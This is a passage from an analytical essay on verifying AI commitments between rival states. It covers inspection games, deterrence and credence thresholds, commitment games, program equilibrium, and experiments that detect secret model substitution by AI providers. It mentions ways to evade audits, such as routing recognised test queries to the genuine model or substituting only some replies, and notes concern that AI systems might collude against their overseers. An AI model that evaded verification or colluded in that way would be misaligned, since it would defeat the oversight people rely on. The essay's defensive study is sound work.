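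Here, d is the smallest number of launch computers State A would have to alter to gain something important. If the computers work independently and a surprise attack needs ten of them, State B can check 42 out of 200. If one central machine controls all the others, State A needs to alter only that one. State B should then check the central machine every time, since a random sample would probably miss it.

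The rule also assumes that nothing changes while the inspectors choose which computers to check. The IAEA lists "borrowing" among the ways to conceal a theft, where a state brings in material from another site until the inspectors have left. State A could do the same more easily by reinstalling the published program when it hears that inspectors are coming. The inspectors would then find nothing even if they checked all 200 computers, unless the computers kept a record that State A could not alter.

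The rule also doesn't cover secret sites. Baker found that an earlier version of the IAEA's system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. If State A would run its alternative program on a secret computer, a 90 percent chance of detection at declared sites is almost irrelevant.

### New START's inspections

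New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, with up to ten at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers and up to eight at places that held only non-deployed systems. At a missile or submarine base, inspectors could choose one deployed missile and count its warheads.

Suppose Russia had 400 deployed missiles and put extra warheads on ten of them. If each of the year's ten base inspections examined one missile chosen at random, the Americans would have about a 22 percent chance of finding an overloaded one. Raising that chance to 90 percent would take 83 inspections. With ten inspections, the chance would reach about 90 percent only if Russia had overloaded a fifth of its missiles.

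Whether this is good enough depends on the size of the violation. Three extra warheads on each of ten missiles would add 30, about 2 percent of the treaty's limit of 1,550, while three extra on each of 80 missiles would add 240, or about 15 percent. The inspections would probably miss the small violation and catch the large one, as Harold Brown's "double bind" requires.

The real odds were different, because inspectors chose bases as well as missiles and some inspections went to bomber bases. New START also used data exchanges, notifications and a ban on interfering with satellites as well as inspections, and Woolf describes a verifiable treaty as a web of provisions that support one another. She adds that both governments wanted inspections to be cheaper and less disruptive to military operations than START's. There is no sign that anyone derived the number 18 from a target detection probability.

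### The deterrence threshold

Is a 22 percent chance of detection enough? Suppose a state gains g if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses L if its rival catches it. If it complies, it gains and loses nothing. With detection probability p, cheating gives it on average:

(1 − p) × g − p × L

Cheating does not pay if this is zero or less, which means:

p ≥ g / (g + L)

If a state expects to lose four times as much from being caught as it could gain by escaping detection (g = 1, L = 4), the threshold is 1/5, or 20 percent, so a 22 percent chance of detection would be just enough to deter it. The threshold rises to 50 percent if the loss equals the gain, and to 90 percent if the gain is nine times the loss.

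The formula explains why verification could be "adequate" even when detection was far from certain. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) gives percentages for Brown's scale of confidence. "High confidence" meant a 90 to 100 percent chance of detection, "low" meant 10 to 50 percent, and "very low" meant less than 10 percent. By the formula, a limit that American intelligence could monitor only with low confidence might still deter cheating if the punishment was several times the gain.

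Nobody can measure g or L, and deterrence depends on what the other side's leaders believe them to be. If State B builds a monitoring system with a 20 percent chance of detection, and State A thinks the loss from being caught would be only three times the gain, the threshold is 25 percent and State A will cheat. A system with a 50 percent chance would still deter State A even if the loss were no larger than the gain. But the true detection probability won't deter State A if it wrongly believes it has found a way around the sensors.

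The detection probability needed to deter cheating also differs between countries. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes a controversy over this within the IAEA. For a single state, choosing a detection probability can replace estimating what the state would gain and lose by cheating. This doesn't work for many states with different incentives, but some administrators wanted to do it anyway, and the statistician Carl Bennett said they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem".

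### How false alarms weaken deterrence

A state that obeys the rules may still suffer if its rival accuses it by mistake. Suppose false alarms happen with probability f and cost the state the same L as a correct accusation. Complying then gives it −f × L on average, where before it gave zero. Cheating does not pay if:

(1 − p) × g − p × L ≤ −f × L

which gives:

p ≥ (g + f × L) / (g + L)

False alarms raise the threshold because State A has less reason to comply if it might be punished anyway. With g = 1, L = 4 and a 5 percent false alarm rate, the threshold rises from 20 percent to (1 + 0.2) / 5, or 24 percent. If State B's device raised a false alarm half the time, the threshold would be 60 percent.

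A monitoring system that reports violations equally often for honest and dishonest states deters nobody, unless it reports one every time. In a related criticism of Brown's scale, O'Neill argues that a single detection probability can't describe the quality of a monitoring system, because a government could achieve a perfect detection rate by declaring a violation however weak the evidence.

The nuclear test limit shows how this works. For a country tempted to test at 200 kilotons, and a rival whose estimates have an uncertainty factor of 1.5, the chance of detection compares with the chance needed for deterrence as follows:

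| Accuse if the estimate is above | False alarm rate | Chance of catching the 200-kiloton test | Chance needed if L is 4 times g | Chance needed if L equals g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 92% | 60% | 75% |
| 190 kilotons | 13% | 60% | 30% | 56% |
| 225 kilotons | 2.5% | 28% | 22% | 51% |
| 300 kilotons | under 0.1% | 2.5% | 20% | 50% |

If the punishment is four times the gain from cheating, even the 225-kiloton line deters the test. If the punishment only equals the gain, the rival has to lower the line to about 190 kilotons to deter the test, and accept many more false alarms.

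*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger 1991), a paper for the Livermore weapons laboratory, uses the same kind of example. In its model, the monitoring side does best by choosing the line that gives the fewest false alarms while still deterring its rival. That line only just deters the rival, so a small error in estimating the rival's motives can turn full compliance into full violation. In the table, the 225-kiloton line works if L is four times g but fails if L is only twice g, when the necessary chance of detection is 35 percent. Weissenberger therefore thought it natural to leave some margin.

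Monitoring can do more harm than good. Suppose it leads to a false accusation 5 percent of the time, and each false accusation destroys half the agreement's value to State B. State B then loses an average of 2.5 percent of that value to false accusations, while an undetected violation would destroy all of it. If State B thinks the chance that State A would cheat unmonitored is below 2.5 percent, then under Weissenberger's rule it should not monitor. Few people would apply this rule to a hostile nuclear power, but it may explain why friendly countries sign agreements with almost no verification.

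### Why some models predict occasional cheating

The analysis so far assumes that the monitoring side makes no decisions after setting up its system. In practice, inspections cost money and cause friction, so a government may decide against one. Mathematicians have studied this problem as "inspection games" since the early 1960s.

Suppose each inspection is certain to catch a violation. With g = 1 and L = 4, State B needs to inspect at least 20 percent of the time. But if State A always complies, State B has no reason to spend money on inspections. Once State B stops inspecting, State A has a reason to cheat. State B then has a reason to start inspecting again, so neither side can settle on a fixed choice.

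The solution is for both states to act at random. State B inspects 20 percent of the time, so State A does equally well on average whether it cheats or complies. State A cheats just often enough to make an inspection worth its cost. If an inspection costs 1 and catching a violation is worth 20 to State B, State A cheats 5 percent of the time. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium, because both sides act at random and neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

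If L rises from 4 to 9, State B can inspect half as often, but State A still cheats 5 percent of the time, because that figure depends only on State B's costs and benefits. The heavier punishment saves State B money without improving compliance. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, also found that, paradoxically, the better the verification technology is, the less often a state will use it. In the example, if inspections caught only half of violations, State B would have to inspect 40 percent of the time instead of 20. Better technology still reduces cheating here, since State A would cheat 10 percent of the time under the weaker inspections instead of 5.

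The idea that State A cheats at random is more plausible if it means that State B cannot predict what State A will do, and that some cheating will continue as long as State B inspects only when it is suspicious enough to pay for an inspection. It's hard to believe that governments literally choose at random whether to break a treaty.

Michael Maschler showed in the 1960s that the inspector can do better by committing in advance. The inspector announces that a roulette wheel or similar device will decide when to inspect, and lets the other side confirm the odds (von Stengel 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*). The probability of inspection is the same as before, but the other side now complies as long as inspections remain. In the example, State B would still inspect 20 percent of the time, and State A's cheating would fall from 5 percent to zero. In theory, State A is indifferent between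 cheating and complying at exactly 20 percent, so State B might prefer to inspect 21 percent of the time.

The commitment has to be believable, because once State A complies, State B would save money by skipping the inspections. Weissenberger reports that Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour called this kind of commitment an "inducement strategy", and notes that it is not an equilibrium in the usual sense because the inspector is always tempted to abandon it. A sealed device that checks State A's computers automatically would help, since State B could not skip a check. State B would still have to decide whether to respond to an alarm, and responding also has drawbacks.

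Avenhaus and Krieger studied many games based on IAEA inspections and found that, except in borderline cases, the inspected side either always complied or always cheated, rather than cheating occasionally as some other models predict. They write that an intuitive explanation remains to be found. Part of the reason may be that their inspectors have a fixed budget and gain nothing by skipping inspections.

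### When inspections run out

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied how an inspector should use a fixed number of inspections, whether of items on a production line or of seismic events under a test ban. The cheating side can count the inspections and wait until the inspector has none left.

Suppose State B has one inspection to use in the next two months, and g = 1 and L = 4 as before. In von Stengel's version of Dresher's model, State B's best plan is to inspect in the first month with probability 1/6 and otherwise save the inspection for the second month. State A can still gain 1/6 on average, with no risk of being caught, by waiting a month and cheating only if State B has already used the inspection.

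State B would do better to decide at random each month whether to inspect, with a little over a 20 percent chance each time. State A would then risk inspection every month. State B would carry out only about 0.4 inspections on average, but it would need the right to two, in case both months were selected. So an agreement on military AI should probably allow more inspections than either side expects to use. An annual quota like New START's is less of a problem for missiles, because extra warheads installed in December would probably still be there in January. But State A could swap a program on the day of the last inspection and restore it before the new year.

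An inspection agency also has to decide where to put its effort. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers an agency, such as the IAEA, that inspects two countries. If inspectors find most of the evidence in their first few hours at a site, the agency should divide its time between the two countries. If a small team can achieve very little, the agency should choose one country at random and send everyone there. Examining a military computer may be more like the second case, because half a team might not be able to open it safely.

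### Using time instead of probability

A detection probability does not show how long a violation lasted. The longer a violation goes unnoticed, the more a state may gain from it. Avenhaus and Krieger assume that inspectors always discover a violation in the end, so the state only chooses whether to start one and when. It gains an amount d for each month the violation lasts and pays a penalty b when the inspectors find it. It complies if the average time to detection is less than:

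b / d

If a violation is worth 1 a month and the penalty is 2, inspectors have to find it within two months on average.

In one example, inspectors carry out a thorough inspection at the end of the fourth month and a single extra inspection at the end of the first, second or third. A state that knew the date of the extra inspection could start cheating just afterwards. The inspectors should therefore choose the first date with probability 1/3, the second with probability 1/2 and the third with probability 1/6. The average time to detection is then at most 11/6 months, or just under eight weeks, whenever the state starts cheating. This is short enough to deter a state that faces a penalty of 2, but not one that faces a penalty of 1.5.

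The inspectors can use these probabilities without knowing b or d, which is an advantage because they can only guess at a government's motives. But they still won't know whether their best plan is good enough.

The assumption that cheating brings a steady gain suits some violations better than others. It suits the secret collection of plutonium, which brings a state closer to a bomb each month. It suits a swapped launch program less well, because the program might be worth nothing to State A for years and then suddenly be worth a great deal. *Timely inspection and deterrence* fits that case better because it models inspections that must find a violation within a "critical time".

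### Weak punishment and decisive gains

The threshold formula assumes that the rival punishes every violation it detects, which Iklé doubted. If State B responds to only one in ten of the violations it detects, and State A keeps its gain when there is no response, even perfect detection creates only a 10% risk of punishment. Deterring State A when g = 1 and L = 4 requires a 20% risk, so State B would have to respond to at least one in five violations.

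If State B can only respond by putting its missiles back on alert, L is zero and the formula gives a threshold of 100 percent. Even if detection were certain, State A would lose nothing by trying to cheat.

Some governments would rather cheat and be caught than comply. Weissenberger calls them "violators" and shows that no probability of detection will deter them. If the former Soviet officials told the truth about the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet government was a violator in that case. The remedy is to change what the government gains or loses, as the United States eventually did when it made the radar an obstacle to START.

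When the gain from cheating is very large, even a high chance of detection may not deter it. Suppose State A believes that a surprise attack would disarm State B, and that this is worth 99 times what it would lose if State B caught it preparing. Deterring State A would then require a chance of detection above 99 percent. A sampling plan with a 90 percent chance of detection, which the IAEA would rate as high, would fall well short. Detection would also have to come before the attack, since a successful attack might leave State B unable to respond.

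State B can lower the threshold by reducing what an attack would achieve, for example by keeping submarines that would survive it. Doubt about the outcome can also lower it. If State A thinks it has an even chance of disarming State B, and would lose as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, its average gain is zero and so is the threshold. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that agreements that only promise each side a warning of the other's progress in AI are most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would last.

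The formula includes State A's gains and losses but not State B's. That may be acceptable for the nuclear test limit, where missing one 200-kiloton test would do little harm, but it is much less acceptable for a launch program. If State B settles for the adequate standard with a 20 percent chance of detection, but has misjudged State A, four out of five swaps will go undetected, and State B might lose its missiles as a result of one of them.

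## How sure a rival must be before relying on the commitment

State B can never be certain that State A is complying, so it has to decide how probable compliance must be to justify the risk of taking its missiles off alert.

### The credence threshold

Suppose standing down gains State B an amount b if State A complies and costs it c if State A does not. Staying on alert gains and loses nothing. If State B's credence in compliance is q, standing down is worth on average:

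q × b − (1 − q) × c

This is zero or more when:

q ≥ c / (b + c)

If b is 1 and c is 99, State B should stand down only if it is at least 99 percent sure. The formula resembles the one for deterring State A, but it uses State B's gains and losses and gives a credence instead of a detection probability.

Modest assumptions can produce even a ratio of 99 to 1. Suppose that coming off alert removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental nuclear war but adds a 1 in 10 chance of a surprise attack if State A is cheating. If the two wars would be equally bad, c is 100 times b and the threshold is just over 99 percent. An adviser who thought accidental war ten times as likely would put the threshold at about 91 percent. Two advisers could therefore agree about the evidence that State A is complying and still disagree about whether to stand down.

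Submarines that could survive a surprise attack would lower this threshold too. If they cut c from 99 to 9, 90 percent confidence would be enough. State B could also stand down in stages. Taking half its missiles off alert might bring half the benefit, but if the other half could still retaliate, the loss from being wrong might fall to 5. The threshold for this smaller step would be about 91 percent.

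### What a passed test shows

Statisticians call State B's credence before a test the prior. If the test has a detection probability p and a false alarm rate f, Bayes' rule gives the credence after a pass:

prior × (1 − f) / [prior × (1 − f) + (1 − prior) × (1 − p)]

The numerator is the chance that State A complies and passes the test. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that State A is cheating and the test misses it.

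Suppose State B thinks its rival is equally likely to be complying or violating, and the test has a 5 percent false alarm rate. If the test catches 90 percent of violations, a pass raises State B's confidence that the rival is complying to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05), or about 90.5 percent. If it catches 99 percent, a pass raises that confidence to about 98.96 percent, still slightly short of a 99 percent threshold.

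| Prior | Credence after passing a test with 50% detection | 90% detection | 99% detection | Detection needed to reach 99% credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32.2% | 70.4% | 96.0% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 65.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.04% |
| 80% | 88.4% | 97.4% | 99.7% | 96.2% |
| 90% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 91.4% |
| 95% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 81.8% |

False alarms have little effect on how sure State B can be after State A passes a test. If State B is 50 percent sure beforehand that State A is complying, and the test has a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation, eliminating false alarms would raise its confidence after a pass only from 90.5 to 90.9 percent. False alarms matter much more when the test raises an alarm. If State B was 90 percent sure beforehand and the same test raises an alarm, there is still a one in three chance that State A is complying. State B should go back on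 alert, because 33 percent is far below the confidence it needs to rely on the commitment. If it ran the test every month, an honest State A would have a 46 percent chance of setting off at least one false alarm within a year.

The detection probability has to cover every way of cheating. Suppose the test catches 99 percent of swapped programs at declared sites, but if State A cheats, there is a one in four chance that it would use a secret second system that the test can't detect. The overall detection probability is then only about 74 percent, and a pass raises State B's credence that State A is complying from 50 percent to about 79 percent.

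If State A passes two independent tests that each have a 90 percent chance of detecting cheating, State B's confidence that State A is complying would rise from 50 percent to about 98.9 percent. But if a cheating State A has a 5 percent chance of having found a way around every test, State B's confidence can't rise above about 95 percent, however many tests State A passes.

### When a test deters but does not reassure

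If the false alarm rate is 5 percent, a 24 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a state that loses four times as much from being caught as it gains from cheating. A test that catches half of all violations would easily deter it. But a pass on that test raises State B's confidence that its rival is complying only from 50 percent to 65.5 percent, which is far too low for State B to stand down.

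This looks contradictory, because State B ought to be confident if the test deters State A. It would be, if it knew what State A stood to gain and lose. In practice State B has to consider several kinds of government that State A might have. Suppose it thinks there is:

- a 50 percent chance that State A would comply with no test at all
- a 40 percent chance that State A would cheat unless a test deterred it
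- a 10 percent chance that State A would cheat whatever the test

Without a test, State B is 50 percent confident that its rival is keeping the commitment. Once both sides know that a test that deters violations is in place, State B's confidence rises to 90 percent, even before it sees a result. A pass then raises it to 94.5 percent if the test catches half of violations, 98.8 percent if it catches 90 percent, and 99.9 percent if it catches 99 percent.

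Meeting the adequate standard provides some reassurance by deterring governments other than those Weissenberger calls "violators". If State B put the chance of facing a violator at 1 percent instead of 10, it would reach its threshold without seeing a test result, as long as the test deterred everyone else. At 10 percent, it would need a test that catches at least 91.4 percent of violations. Disagreements about whether monitoring is good enough may therefore come from different estimates of this chance.

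A sensor can have one of these effects without the other. A sensor that State A doesn't know about can't deter it, so State B's prior stays at 50 percent, although a clean reading is still evidence of compliance. A fake sensor that State A believes is real would raise the prior to 90 percent, but State B would learn nothing from its readings.

### Bagwell's argument

If State B is more than 99.94 percent sure before the test that State A is complying, it will still be more than 99 percent sure after an alarm from the 90 percent test. It should therefore treat the alarm as false and stay off alert. But if State A expects State B to ignore alarms, State A has no reason to comply.

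The economist Kyle Bagwell made a general argument from this kind of reasoning in *Commitment and observability in games* (1995). Economists had long known that moving first can be an advantage. For example, a firm that visibly commits to a large output can make a competitor produce less. Bagwell asked what happens if the competitor sees the commitment slightly imperfectly.

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs in Bagwell's example. The choices have new labels here to fit a commitment between states. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

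| | Follower relies on the commitment | Follower does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps the commitment | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader breaks the commitment | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets 1 more by breaking the commitment, whatever the follower does. The follower gets more by relying on the commitment if the leader keeps it (2 rather than 1), and more by not relying on it if the leader breaks it (4 rather than 3). If they choose at the same time, the leader breaks the commitment, the follower doesn't rely on it, and each gets 4.

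If the leader goes first and the follower sees the choice perfectly, the leader does better. It keeps the commitment, the follower relies on it, and the leader gets a payoff of 5.

Now suppose the follower misreads the leader's choice 1 percent of the time. There is then no equilibrium in which the leader always keeps the commitment. If there were, the follower would know in advance that the leader would keep it, so it would dismiss any report of a breach as an error and rely on the commitment regardless. The leader could then break the commitment and get 6 instead of 5. The only equilibrium in pure strategies, where neither player randomizes, is the one in which the leader breaks the commitment and the follower ignores the report. A 1 percent error rate therefore removes the whole advantage of going first, and so would an error rate of one in a million.

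Bagwell's payoffs describe competing firms and fit State B imperfectly. The follower in the table gets 4 without a commitment and 2 with one, so it would prefer that the leader could not commit, while State B would welcome a commitment that State A kept. This difference doesn't affect the argument, which requires only that the leader is always tempted to cheat and that the follower wants to rely on the commitment exactly when the leader keeps it.

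### Replies to Bagwell

The best-known reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997), points out that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out mixed equilibria like those in inspection games. Bagwell's game has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome is close to that of full commitment when the error rate is small.

When the signal is 99 percent accurate, the leader in this equilibrium keeps the commitment 99 percent of the time. The follower relies on it after every good report and after about 49 percent of bad ones. A bad report is equally likely to be a real breach or an error, so the follower does equally well whether or not it relies on the commitment. It stops relying on the commitment after bad reports just often enough that the leader gains nothing by cheating more. The leader gets about 4.99 on average, almost the full 5. Turocy's calculations show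 that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the signal is right at least 75 percent of the time.

The same method gives a figure for State B. Suppose State A has the leader's payoffs, State B must be 99 percent sure before relying on the commitment, and the test has a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate. In the equilibrium closest to full commitment, State A cheats about once in 1,800 times, and State B goes back on alert after about 59 percent of alarms. State A cheats so rarely because State B has so much to lose that it would go back on alert after every alarm if cheating were any more common.

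Van Damme and Hurkens argued that rational players should settle on the equilibrium close to full commitment, but an equilibrium without commitment still exists. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) asked which equilibrium a population would reach if its members gradually adopted strategies that worked better. Most of the learning processes they studied could end with no commitment, and in typical cases this was the only long-run result, even with very small errors. Only one process always led to commitment, and it required players to know an unrealistic amount about what everyone else was doing.

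*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested the game on students in Berlin, who behaved differently. Leaders and followers met a new anonymous partner each round, and followers got a wrong report in 1 percent or 10 percent of cases. With 1 percent errors, 13 of 20 leaders chose to commit in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10 percent errors, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session, 9 of 11 leaders committed in each of the last three rounds. Leaders committed more often as they learned that followers mostly took the report at face value. In the games with errors, followers ignored a report of commitment in only 16 of 212 cases.

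This is good evidence that Bagwell's result doesn't describe experienced players in a simple game, but weaker evidence about nuclear rivals. The students played for a few marks, found out the truth after every round and could make several mistakes while learning to play. State B might make the decision only once, and could lose its missiles if it believed a false report.

Other papers find that the answer depends on details of the model. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the analysis to games with many leaders and followers. It showed that, except in games with unusual coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation approximately survives when errors are small. *The Fragility of Commitment* found that even a small cost of looking can destroy the value of a commitment, because a follower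 who is already sure what they would see has no reason to look, but that the value returns if players are less than fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) modeled a contest in which the second player can observe the first player's move more accurately at a cost, and found a mixed equilibrium that preserved the full value of commitment.

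State B's most useful reply comes from doubt about State A. In Bagwell's model, the follower knows exactly what the leader wants, so it can be certain that a bad report is an error. Oechssler and Schlag mention a finding by another economist, Adolph, that commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes in carrying out their choices. A bad report might then be true, so the follower has a reason to act on it.

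The possibility that nothing will deter State A has the same effect. Suppose the test catches 99 percent of violations, has a 5 percent false alarm rate and deters every government that a test could deter. State B should then stand down after a pass and go back on alert after an alarm, if it thinks the chance that State A is undeterrable is between about 0.05 and 49 percent. Below that range it would ignore alarms, as in Bagwell's argument, and above it State B would stay on alert even after a pass. With 90 percent detection, the range shrinks to between about 0.06 and 9 percent. Few nuclear rivals trust each other enough to fall below either range, so Bagwell's problem is probably more serious for close allies than for State A and State B.

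### Programs that read each other

Computer scientists have studied commitments made as published code. In *Program equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz considered players who each submit a program to act for them, where each program can read the other before it acts.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two states each get 2 if both stand down and 0 if neither does. If only one stands down, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. Each state does better by staying on alert, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.

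In Tennenholtz's solution, as *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes it, both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and otherwise defects. Here both states would stand down and each get 2. If one submitted a different program, the other's program would stay on alert, and the state that switched would get at most 0. Neither can gain by switching, so the agreement holds without outside enforcement.

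Exact copying is brittle because an extra space in one program would end cooperation. It would also require rivals to run identical missile-command software. Later work allows the programs to differ. One type of program cooperates only if it can find a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. A theorem in logic shows that two such programs do cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks this result and many others with the proof-checking software Lean.

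Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proofs are hard to obtain for a large neural network. They study programs that simulate the other program and respond to what it does. Each program occasionally cooperates without running the simulation, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. Simulation might suit a trained model better than proof, but State A would have to give State B a working copy of its launch model, which State B could then search for weaknesses.

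All of these results assume that the program a player reads is the program that runs. In Tennenholtz's model a shared computer guarantees this, because it executes the same file it reads. Rival militaries have no shared computer, so they would need a deployment proof instead. Program equilibrium therefore shows how much State A and State B could gain from a perfect deployment proof, but it doesn't show how to get one or how good an imperfect one must be.

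### Partial transparency

The philosopher David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) considers a case between full transparency and none. It compares honest people, who keep agreements with anyone they expect to do the same, with cheats, who break agreements whenever they benefit. People are "translucent" if others can tell which kind they are more reliably than by guessing, but without certainty. Honest people then do better than cheats if they recognise one another often enough compared with how often cheats exploit them. For instance, if half the population is honest and the four possible outcomes are evenly spaced in value, the chance that two honest people cooperate when they meet must be more than three times the chance that a cheat exploits an honest person when they meet.

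Game theorists later turned translucency into a formal assumption. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, studied players who believe that if they change their plans, the other side may notice and change its plans too. Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. They found that cooperating is rational exactly when:

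chance of being noticed × chance that the other side would otherwise cooperate × benefit of its cooperation ≥ cost of cooperating

If the benefit is 5, the cost is 1 and the other side would otherwise cooperate 80 percent of the time, a 25 percent chance of being noticed is enough. As with the deterrence threshold, the relevant chance is the potential cheat's own estimate. Under the formula, State A also has less reason to comply if it doubts that State B will stand down at all. State B may therefore weaken the incentive it relies on if it demands almost perfect proof.

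The information that passes between the two sides can be very limited. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues let each program see only one number, which measures how different the two programs are. In their main example, the number includes a random error between 0 and 1, and each program cooperates if the number is no higher than a limit its owner has set. If both owners set the limit at 1, the programs always cooperate and each owner gets 3. If one owner lowers the limit to 0.9, that owner's program defects 20 percent of the time. But the programs now differ by 0.1, so the other program defects 10 percent of the time, and the owner who lowered the limit gets 2.9 on average.

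Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a signal with only two values, "same" or "different", can support any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure against a hostile opponent. Wärneryd (2014), in *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, reached a similar result for players who can see only which broad class the other's rule belongs to. These results are encouraging because State A might be willing to show that its program matches a sealed reference copy without revealing the program itself. But the signal must be credible and respond to the changes that matter. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine that a mediator might provide it.

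Duclaux and colleagues measured how much transparency cooperation needs by having eight simple programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received an imperfect signal about its opponent's identity and cooperated only if it thought the opponent was likely enough to be one it was willing to cooperate with. The minimum probability it required, which the researchers call "caution", plays the same role as State B's credence threshold. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed.

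When signals were based on how the programs behave, full cooperation became possible at 50 percent caution once transparency reached 14 percent. At 80 percent caution, full cooperation became possible at 48 percent transparency, while at 47 percent the programs always defected in equilibrium. At 100 percent caution, cooperation required complete transparency. The exact figures depend on these eight programs and on assumptions about unresolved questions in logic, so they don't carry over to military software. Still, a state with a 99 percent threshold would probably need to see much more than one with a 50 percent threshold. Duclaux and colleagues worry about this kind of cooperation because AI systems that can read each other might collude against the people overseeing them.

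Duclaux and colleagues also proved that partial transparency is useless if each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. The only stable outcomes in pure strategies are then those of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. This holds however much else the signal reveals. They give the example of testing a program on sample inputs, which can deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish the samples from real use.

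## What experiments show about proving which AI model is running

Companies that sell access to AI models face much the same suspicion as State A. A customer pays for one model but sees only the text that comes back, so the company could save money by secretly using a cheaper one. Researchers have tested several ways to catch this, and their results include measured detection and false alarm rates for a deployment proof, which the debate over military AI mostly lacks.

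Nearly all of this work uses large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers often test whether they can detect a "quantised" copy, which stores the same weights less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run. Such a copy is hard to detect because it behaves almost like the original.

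### Comparing a model's outputs with a trusted copy

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to a commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model it claimed to run. They collected several answers to each prompt from both and counted how often two answers had the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source match each other clearly more often than they match answers from the other source, the service is probably running something different. To set the threshold for a suspicious gap, they compared the trusted copy with itself many times and chose a value that gave a 5 percent false alarm rate.

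With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but detected swaps between some closely related ones only about 75 percent of the time. It also detected extra training on just 1,000 examples more than half the time. When Gao and colleagues audited 31 services in summer 2024, at less than $1 each, they flagged 11, of which a 5 percent false alarm rate would explain only one or two.

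A dishonest provider can make detection harder by cheating only some of the time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that if a quantised copy answered 20 percent of requests, this kind of test flagged the provider about as rarely as it would an honest one. They also trained text classifiers to recognise quantised copies from their writing, using 10,000 samples from each version. The classifiers were right about 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

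Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for partial cheating. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as the "temperature", which controls how random its choices are. A change of settings tends to shift every reply, while a substitute model adds a few odd ones. The test therefore has three steps:

1. Use a trusted copy to calculate how improbable each reply is.
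2. Find the single temperature that best fits the whole batch of replies.
3. Count the replies that are still very improbable, and flag the service if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

The researchers collected 143,955 replies and tested 26 services that appeared to be honest. In audits of 200 requests, no service had a false alarm rate above 6.9 percent. An audit cost less than 16 cents in service charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models.

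The table shows how often the test caught a service that claimed to run a model called Qwen3.8-27B but answered 10 percent of requests with a substitute:

| Substitute | Detected from short replies | Detected from longer replies |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another company | 100% | 100% |
| A smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| The previous version, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
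| The previous version, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

When the last substitute answered a quarter of all requests, the test still caught it at most 7 percent of the time in longer replies, even with 400 requests. This is worrying for State B, because a secretly edited launch program would probably resemble the published one more closely than it would resemble a program from another country.

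False alarms also depend on how well the tester understands honest differences in how a model is run. When Mei and colleagues left one common group of settings out of their calibration, the false alarm rate for the model developer's own service rose to 26.9 percent. A different test, in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), flagged a complete substitution 78 percent of the time and an honest change in how much reasoning the model did 61 percent of the time, so a tester could tell little from an alarm about which had happened. American seismologists had a similar problem when they estimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests as if the rock there were the same as in Nevada.

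All of these tests work only if the substitute answers some of the tester's questions. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise likely test questions and send only those to the genuine model. State A could do the same by using the published program in every exercise and the substitute only in a real crisis.

### Recomputing the outputs

A verifier can learn more from each reply by recomputing it. Language models choose tokens partly at random, but the computer generates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed. A verifier who knows the seed can generate the same numbers, and so should get the same reply.

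In practice, small rounding differences get in the way, because computers may add the same numbers in a different order. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a study that ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same software, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. Their own method, Token-DiFR, allows for this:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the model, the settings and the seed.
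2. The provider generates a reply and hands it over.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole reply into a trusted copy of the model, which scores every possible token at each position.
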